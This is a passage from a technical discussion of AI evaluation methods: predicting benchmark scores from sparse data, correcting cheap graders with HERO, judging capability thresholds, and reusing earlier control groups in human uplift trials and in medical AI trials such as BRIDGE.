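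Fitting BenchPress to more recent models also improved its predictions. In one test, the table was divided into thirds by release date, and BenchPress used three known scores per model to predict the other scores of the newest third. Its predictions were better when it was fitted to the middle third than when it was fitted to the oldest. Age may not be the whole explanation, because developers report newer models on different benchmarks, and the oldest third may have had fewer scores on the relevant ones.

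BenchPress also gives a 90% interval for each prediction, about 27 points wide. A second model estimates each prediction's risk from how much relevant data there is and how much several prediction methods disagree. The procedure then divides the actual errors on other hidden scores by their estimated risks and finds the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. It multiplies the new prediction's risk by that value to set the interval's width.

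This guarantees 90% coverage only if the new prediction's ratio of error to risk behaves like a random draw from the earlier ratios. The earlier ratios came from hiding scores at random in the full table, where later models were still visible, rather than from the release-date test. Predictions for a model released next month may therefore have larger errors for the same estimated risk. Even if the assumption holds, 90% is an average, and coverage for an unusual model could be well below it.

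### Comparing the answers of different models

A published score leaves out the model's individual answers. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use the stored text of those answers instead. Their method can compare two models that never answered the same question. In Every Eval Ever, a public store of item-level results, 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common.

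As in the GPQA test of FAQ, a language model converts text into lists of numbers, here for the answers as well as the questions. The method then calculates the similarity of two models as

Σ w(q, q′)·s(a, a′) / Σ w(q, q′).

The sums run over every pair of a question q that the first model answered and a question q′ that the second model answered. The weight w is large when the questions are alike, and s measures how alike the answers a and a′ are. Two models therefore count as similar if they solve similar algebra problems in a similar way, even if the problems were different. The method places all the models in an eight-dimensional space and predicts a new model's score from the five nearest models that have scores on the benchmark.

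Helm and colleagues tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. When predicting a new model's scores, they excluded other models from the same developer. The table gives the average prediction error, in percentage points, when the new model answers one or eight questions per task.

| Estimate | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
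|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample score | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Prediction from similar models | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Weighted average of the two | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The largest gains are over the score from a single pass/fail question, which is a very weak alternative because it can only be 0% or 100%. With eight questions, the plain sample score was more accurate than the prediction on HELM, although the weighted average was more accurate than either. For a model that passes about half of a benchmark, 100 random items give an average error of about 4 points, lower than any figure in the table. The method therefore suits someone who wants rough scores on many benchmarks, where even eight questions on each of 18 tasks add up to 144 runs.

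When the new model had answered no questions from the target task, the method had to predict from the model's answers to other tasks. With only ten models and half of the table's entries missing, its average error on HELM was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for the completion method that BenchPress uses. With all 93 models, the errors were nearly equal, at 10.4 and 10.5 points. On Every Eval Ever, the method had a lower error than the completion method even with all 45 models, at 7.0 points compared with 9.6.

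The theory behind the method assumes that the new model and the earlier ones are independent draws from one distribution of models. A new frontier model doesn't fit this description well, since its developer built it to surpass existing models. The predictions in the table are weighted averages of five earlier models' scores, so they can't exceed the highest of those scores and are always too low for a model that sets a new record. Averaging the prediction with the plain sample score only reduces this bias, whereas the correction in AIPW removes it.

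Leaving out the developer's other models helps guard against near copies, but the comparison group still includes newer and stronger models from other companies. Helm and colleagues also removed data at random, but they note that in practice, which data are missing depends on a model's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do.

### Carrying over knowledge about graders

When people or language models grade the answers, an organisation also has a record of how reliable its graders were. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to correct cheap grades in a new round of evaluation that has no expert grades. The method reuses only knowledge about the graders, so the old and new models can have quite different scores.

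HERO describes each grader by two probabilities. In a search for defects, sensitivity is the chance that the grader flags an output that has a defect, and specificity is the chance that the grader passes an output that has none. It estimates both from past rounds in which experts checked a random subset of the outputs. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 20% of a new model's outputs have defects. The grader will flag 0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34% of them. With one grader, HERO's estimate amounts to reversing this calculation:

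(34% − 20%) / (90% + 80% − 100%) = 20%.

With several graders, it combines their verdicts by maximum likelihood and gives more weight to reliable graders.

The graders' error rates must stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose the new model's outputs look unfamiliar and the grader's specificity falls to 70%. The grader then flags 42% of outputs, and correcting for the old error rates gives an estimate of 31% instead of 20%. The new round can only use graders who took part in earlier ones. HERO also assumes that graders make mistakes independently, which would fail if a polished but wrong answer fooled all of them.

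Ruan and colleagues tested HERO on two versions of a model that generates 3D objects. Three of ten cheap graders checked each output for a defect. Experts put the newer version's defect rate at 24%. The cheap graders' majority vote gave 11% on average, with a root-mean-square error of 13.1 percentage points. HERO's estimate was 29%, with a root-mean-square error of 8.0 points.

This is a clear improvement on majority voting, but a small amount of fresh expert grading would probably have worked better. The test used 532 prompts, and experts checked about 53 of the outputs. At a defect rate of 24%, expert grades on a random sample of 53 new outputs would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 5.9 points. The cheap grades could then serve as predictions to make that estimate more precise. If the 24% itself came from a sample of that size, it is uncertain by about 6 points,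 so the test cannot measure HERO's bias very accurately.

HERO's 8.0-point error was measured with a second step, which adjusts the estimate for chance differences between the old and new samples, such as new prompts that happen to be harder than usual. This works for facts about the prompts, provided their distribution has not changed. In the 3D test, however, the adjustment used GPT-5's verdicts on the outputs, which again requires a form of cross-model exchangeability. If the newer version has fewer defects, GPT-5 should flag fewer outputs, and the adjustment would treat part of that real improvement as chance.

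### Ranking models and checking thresholds

Ruan and colleagues write that differences of a few percentage points decide which model a company releases. In the latest Artificial Analysis index, the top three models were one and two points apart. BenchPress's typical errors are larger than these differences. Its intervals are 27 points wide, about as wide as the 90% interval from testing a model on 37 random items when its true score is near 50%. If two models' prediction errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores extends about 19 points on either side of the estimate.

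Errors of this size matter less for a ranking in which most models are far apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in hidden scores and checked whether pairs of models came out in the right order on each benchmark. The order was right for 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart and 83.8% of all untied pairs (both medians over benchmarks). If these were overall averages, accuracy for pairs less than five points apart would be only about 56%, little better than guessing. Most comparisons in the table are easy because its models range from about a billion parameters to GPT-5.5. Picking out the best models was harder. The predicted top 10% on a benchmark contained 72% of the models that belonged there.

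A capability threshold is a fixed score at which, for example, a developer has promised to add safeguards. Deciding whether a model has crossed it requires an accurate score, not just a correct ranking. If BenchPress understated every recent model's score on some benchmark by 6 points, the ranking would stay the same, but several models could cross the threshold unnoticed.

Suppose the threshold is 60% and BenchPress predicts 50%. The 90% interval runs from about 36% to 64%, so the model may already be above the threshold. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the prediction would have to be below about 46%, even if the interval's assumptions hold. If the model were instead tested on 100 random items, a score of 51% would be low enough.

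Those assumptions are least plausible for the models that matter most here, those that might be the first to cross a threshold. Such a model probably has few similar predecessors, and the penalty on large corrections pulls predictions of any unusual strength towards the typical pattern. Tests of dangerous capabilities may also have few published scores. In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the median 80% interval was 32 points wide when they kept only five other models' scores on the target benchmark, and 23 points wide when they kept 20. A prediction far below a threshold could reasonably lower that test's priority, but a prediction near or above the threshold is a reason to run the benchmark.

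## Trials with people: reusing earlier control groups

Some capability thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, which testing the model alone can't measure. Evaluators instead use human uplift trials, which randomly assign participants to attempt a task with or without the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. The control group usually has ordinary internet access, which Anthropic describes as the most easily accessible alternative to a model. Evaluators compare each new model with this same alternative, so they could reuse control participants' results from an earlier trial, much as Li and colleagues reused data from another hospital's patients.

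### What a control group costs

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these novices, 77 had access to several companies' models and 76 had only the internet. The control group's sessions alone came to nearly 12,000 hours of participants' time. An evaluator comparing two models can run the older one again, but repeating a human control group requires new participants. Reusing the results from these 76 controls would roughly halve the number of participants in the next trial.

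Smaller trials could gain even more precision. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic compared 12 PhD-level biologists who used the model with six who had only the internet. If scores vary equally in both groups, the six controls contribute two thirds of the variance of the difference in average scores. Adding the 11 controls from an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 would cut that variance by 43% if the two control groups were exchangeable.

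Stricter standards of evidence make reusing earlier control groups more tempting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. At 80% power, the stricter level requires about 70% more participants.

Borrowing helps less when hardly any controls succeed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends tasks that few or no controls can complete, because a task that most people manage without AI leaves little room to detect uplift. But if the two groups are the same size, and 5% of controls and 30% of the AI group succeed, the control group contributes only 18% of the variance of the estimated uplift, so adding earlier controls can reduce that variance by at most 18%.

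### Which no-AI condition is the baseline

Anthropic measures biological uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, so a control group from 2023 could be a better match than a new one. An evaluator trying to recreate 2023 conditions for a new group would have to remove AI from today's internet, and still could not undo what participants have since learned from using AI.

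Another evaluator may want to know what a new model adds to the tools people already have. The control group then needs today's tools, possibly including older models, and results from earlier control groups will probably understate the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline includes AI assistance. An evaluator has to decide this before reusing old controls, because the choice determines which group is biased when the old and new controls differ. The rest of this section assumes that the evaluator wants to measure uplift over today's internet without a chatbot.

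### How control groups drift

The "internet only" condition is no longer fixed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warn that AI features in search engines make it harder to keep such a control group free of AI, and that participants may use AI after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study laptops and the network, but four of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI tools for the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, but a trial with weaker blocking could have many more such participants.

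Participants also bring more experience with AI each year. Someone who has spent a year asking a chatbot about laboratory methods may do better without it than a similar person in an earlier control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials, and they named shifting user baselines and uneven AI literacy among their main difficulties. The training participants receive also differs between trials. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning the groups, which another trial's controls may lack.

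Recruitment varies widely between studies, and sometimes within one. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, while Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory biology experience. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial with groups of eight to ten people hired through two contracting firms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people without science backgrounds for the written tasks and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience for the coding tasks.

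An evaluator can adjust for such differences only if both studies measured the same traits. In Hong and colleagues' control group, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at one of the main tasks, so that score would be worth recording in every study. Pay is harder to adjust for. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that paying participants could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but warn that it could also attract people who approach the task differently.

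The rules of the task also matter. At Los Alamos, an expert offered help to anyone who got stuck, and three of the five controls finished within two attempts. Hong and colleagues gave no such help. Pooling controls from studies that differ in this way would mix two baselines, even if every participant had the same laptop and search engine.

Across three rounds of Anthropic's virology trial, participants averaged 8.4 critical errors with Claude Opus 4 and a two-day limit, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and four days, and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and three days. Anthropic warns that the time limits may explain some of the differences. Because the model and the time limit changed together, these averages don't show how much each contributed.

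Team sizes and metrics also change between trials. In one Anthropic trial of Mythos Preview, ten individuals each wrote a plan. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams of three, and individual results cannot substitute for team results. In a separate test of biological design, Anthropic added metrics after deciding that they better distinguished recent models, and it could show human scores only for the metrics on which it had participants' data.

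Grading is the one part of an old human study that an evaluator can often repeat. If the organisers kept the participants' written work, graders can mark old and new submissions together without knowing which is which. If they regrade 75 old submissions and 10% of the pass/fail results change, the estimated shift due to grading has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, much smaller than the error in comparing two groups of people.

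McCaslin and colleagues wrote their main criteria for benchmark evaluations, but their criteria for human baselines cover much of what evaluators need to know to reuse a control group. Under these criteria, developers should report how they recruited participants, what qualifications the participants had, how much time and which tools they were allowed, and any performance incentives. For an uplift trial, evaluators also need to know whether anyone helped the participants and how the organisers checked for AI use.

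### Reusing patients when two models agree

BRIDGE, Nercessian and colleagues' design for medical AI trials, is stricter and reuses only past participants whom both the old and the new model flag for extra care, such as an MRI scan. This relies on clinicians following both models, so that a flag from either leads to the same care.

The trial estimates the effect of the extra care among patients whom the new model flags. Let c be the share of these patients whom the old model also flags. The effect is

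Δ = c·Δ_both + (1 − c)·Δ_new,

where Δ_both is the effect among patients flagged by both models and Δ_new is the effect among those flagged only by the new one. Data for Δ_both can come from the old trial, including patients who received the extra care as well as controls. The new trial recruits the patients needed for Δ_new, and tops up the other group if the old trial was too small.

Suppose c is 0.47, and the scans prevent 6 advanced cancers per 1,000 patients flagged by both models and 4 per 1,000 flagged only by the new one. The overall effect is 0.47 × 6 + 0.53 × 4 = 4.9 per 1,000. The design still needs new patients because assuming that Δ_new equals Δ_both would have given 6.

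If a conventional trial of either model would need N patients with the same split between groups, and the old trial was complete, the new trial needs

N′ = N·[(1 − c) + max(0, c − c′)],

where c′ is the share of the old model's flagged patients whom the new model also flags. When both models flag the same number of people in one population, c equals c′ and the saving is simply c. If the new model is more selective, with c = 0.6 and c′ = 0.4, the old trial contains too few patients of the shared kind, and the saving is only 40%.

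Nercessian and colleagues measured c for pairs of real models, each flagging the 5% of cases it rated most at risk.

| Field | Old and new model | Trained to predict the same outcome | Overlap, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | AI-Density, Mirai | No | 2.5% |
| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL, Mirai | Yes | 46.6% |
| Heart disease | SEER, S4-ECG | No | 14.2% |
| Heart disease | ResNet, S4-ECG | Yes | 49.6% |
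| Sepsis | LSTM-Full, GRU-Full | Yes | 52.3% |
| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic, GRU-Full | Yes | 64.8% |

Two models that each flagged a random 5% of cases would overlap by 5%, so an old trial of AI-Density, which predicts breast density, would be nearly useless for evaluating Mirai, which predicts cancer. Counting patients flagged by either of two older models raised the overlap to 48.2% for breast cancer, 55.7% for heart disease and 75.2% for sepsis.

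The breast cancer simulation described earlier assumed that 2% of high-risk patients would develop cancer and that MRI would cut the relative risk by 30%. At $1,500 a scan, reusing 9,503 earlier records saved an estimated $2.85 million. All of that saving came from scans for the 1,901 reused patients in the MRI group. The other 7,602 were controls, so reusing only their records would avoid 7,602 enrolments but no scanning costs. If the earlier trial were only half finished, the number of reusable records and the saving would both halve.

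### What agreement cannot establish

An investigator can check agreement record by record before recruiting anyone, but cannot check mean exchangeability this way, because it depends on how earlier participants would have scored under today's conditions, which nobody observed.

However, agreement shows only that the two models would lead to the same care. BRIDGE also assumes that similar patients who receive the same care have the same expected outcome in both trials. Nercessian and colleagues' checklist covers this assumption, and the last column of the table adds a counterpart for uplift trials.

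| What must match | How to check it | Counterpart in an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population: entry rules, patient mix and disease rates | Compare protocols, recruitment logs and baseline data within each agreement group | Recruitment channel, pay, skill and AI experience |
| Outcome: definition, measurement and follow-up | Compare the procedures for measuring and judging outcomes | Task version, rubric and graders |
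| Intervention: the care that a flag leads to | Compare treatment protocols and the care delivered | Tools, time and help available to controls |
| Implementation: clinicians' compliance and measurement of the models' inputs | Check how often clinicians overruled the model, and compare equipment records | Blocking of AI, and checks that it worked |

Nercessian and colleagues note that reuse could fail if, for example, more high-risk women now take tamoxifen to prevent cancer. Fewer would then develop it than in the old trial, even if both models flag the same women. A new scanner or a change in who attends screening could have a similar effect. Reuse may also repeat the old trial's under-representation of some groups.

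BRIDGE transfers poorly to the AI group in an uplift trial. Hong and colleagues' participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and a single different answer early on could change everything they did next, so an old and a new chatbot will almost never give someone the same help throughout a long task. In the control group, agreement is automatic because participants see no model output in either trial. The BRIDGE rule therefore makes borrowing these controls no safer, and researchers must still justify mean exchangeability.

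### A mixed design

An evaluator can reduce the new control group without eliminating it. Suppose an earlier trial had 75 people in each group, and about half of those without AI completed the task. The table compares ways of testing a new model on 75 people. It uses the earlier variance formula for borrowed controls, with a variance of 0.25 in each group. The rows that allow for drift use an interval widened for a stated maximum bias, as described in the appendix to *Beyond Exchangeability*.

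| New controls | Earlier controls | New participants in total | 95% interval, either side of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | None | 150 | 16.0 points |
| 25 | None | 100 | 22.6 points |
| 25 | 75, assuming no drift | 100 | 15.0 points |
| 25 | 75, allowing 5 points of drift | 100 | 16.4 points |
| 25 | 75, allowing 10 points of drift | 100 | 18.5 points |
| None | 75, assuming no drift | 75 | 16.0 points |

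Allowing for 5 points of drift, the mixed design needs 50 fewer people than the conventional trial to give almost the same interval. On Hong and colleagues' schedule, that would save 7,800 hours of participants' time. Assigning even more of the new participants to the AI group would give a more precise estimate if there were no drift, as the allocation results showed, but it would leave fewer new controls for detecting drift.

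The saving depends on drift being small. If the evaluator assumes no drift and borrows fully, the conventional trial has the smaller typical error once the true drift exceeds 3.8 points. AI in search engines could plausibly cause that much drift. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, 55.3% of controls and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, a difference of 13.5 points that was not quite statistically significant. If a third of a new control group got that much help from AI answers in search results, its success rate would rise by 4.5 points. The mixed design would then overstate the new model's uplift over that control group by about 3.4 points.

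Comparing the success rates of 25 new and 75 earlier controls would detect a 4.5-point gap only about 7% of the time with a test at the 5% level, because the difference has a standard error of 11.5 points. The comparison is even less informative for rare outcomes. Only 6.6% of Hong and colleagues' controls completed their main sequence of tasks, and at that rate a group of 25 has an 18% chance of containing no successes.

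Other data from the 25 new controls can show much more:

- *What they used.* If a third of them received AI answers, their search logs would almost certainly show it. The evaluator could then tighten the blocking or allow for more drift, even though the success rates look alike.
- *How far they got.* Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps. These can reveal a difference in progress when too few people finish to compare completion rates.
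- *How skilled they were at the start.* If both trials gave every participant the same short test before assigning groups, the evaluator could compare all 100 new participants with all 150 earlier ones. For a pass/fail test, the standard error falls to 6.5 points. This detects changes in who takes part, but it misses changes in the tools they use later.

The evaluator has to recruit the new controls and the AI group through the same channel at the same time, and assign people to the two groups at random. Otherwise the new controls are a second external group, and the evaluator has no unbiased comparison to use if the earlier controls prove unsuitable.

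### What published trials have done

No published AI uplift trial appears to have combined earlier controls with new ones in this way, but Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview comes close. Its results include a group that used Opus 4.6 and averaged 6.6 critical errors. The earlier report on Opus 4.6 gives the same figure, which suggests that Anthropic reused the group. Anthropic does not say whether the six internet-only controls also came from the earlier trial. If they did, its finding that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better rests entirely on external controls. Anthropic shows the 11 controls from the Opus 4.5 trial separately for comparison.

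Anthropic also reuses human results to judge models working alone. Its biological design test compares each new model with 57 people whom Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. Another exercise had no measured baseline. Instead, expert graders estimated that the plans two-person teams produced in 16 hours with Mythos 5 would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. Such estimates cost far less than a control group, but a confidence interval based on the number of teams would not account for errors in the graders' judgement.

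Romero-Severson and colleagues consider it unworkable to run a laboratory trial for every model release. They propose one or more large trials, possibly run by a consortium, to find out which steps AI helps people with, followed by cheaper benchmarks based on those steps. Such a trial would also produce a large set of controls that later studies could reuse, if its organisers kept the individual records, search logs and participants' submitted work.
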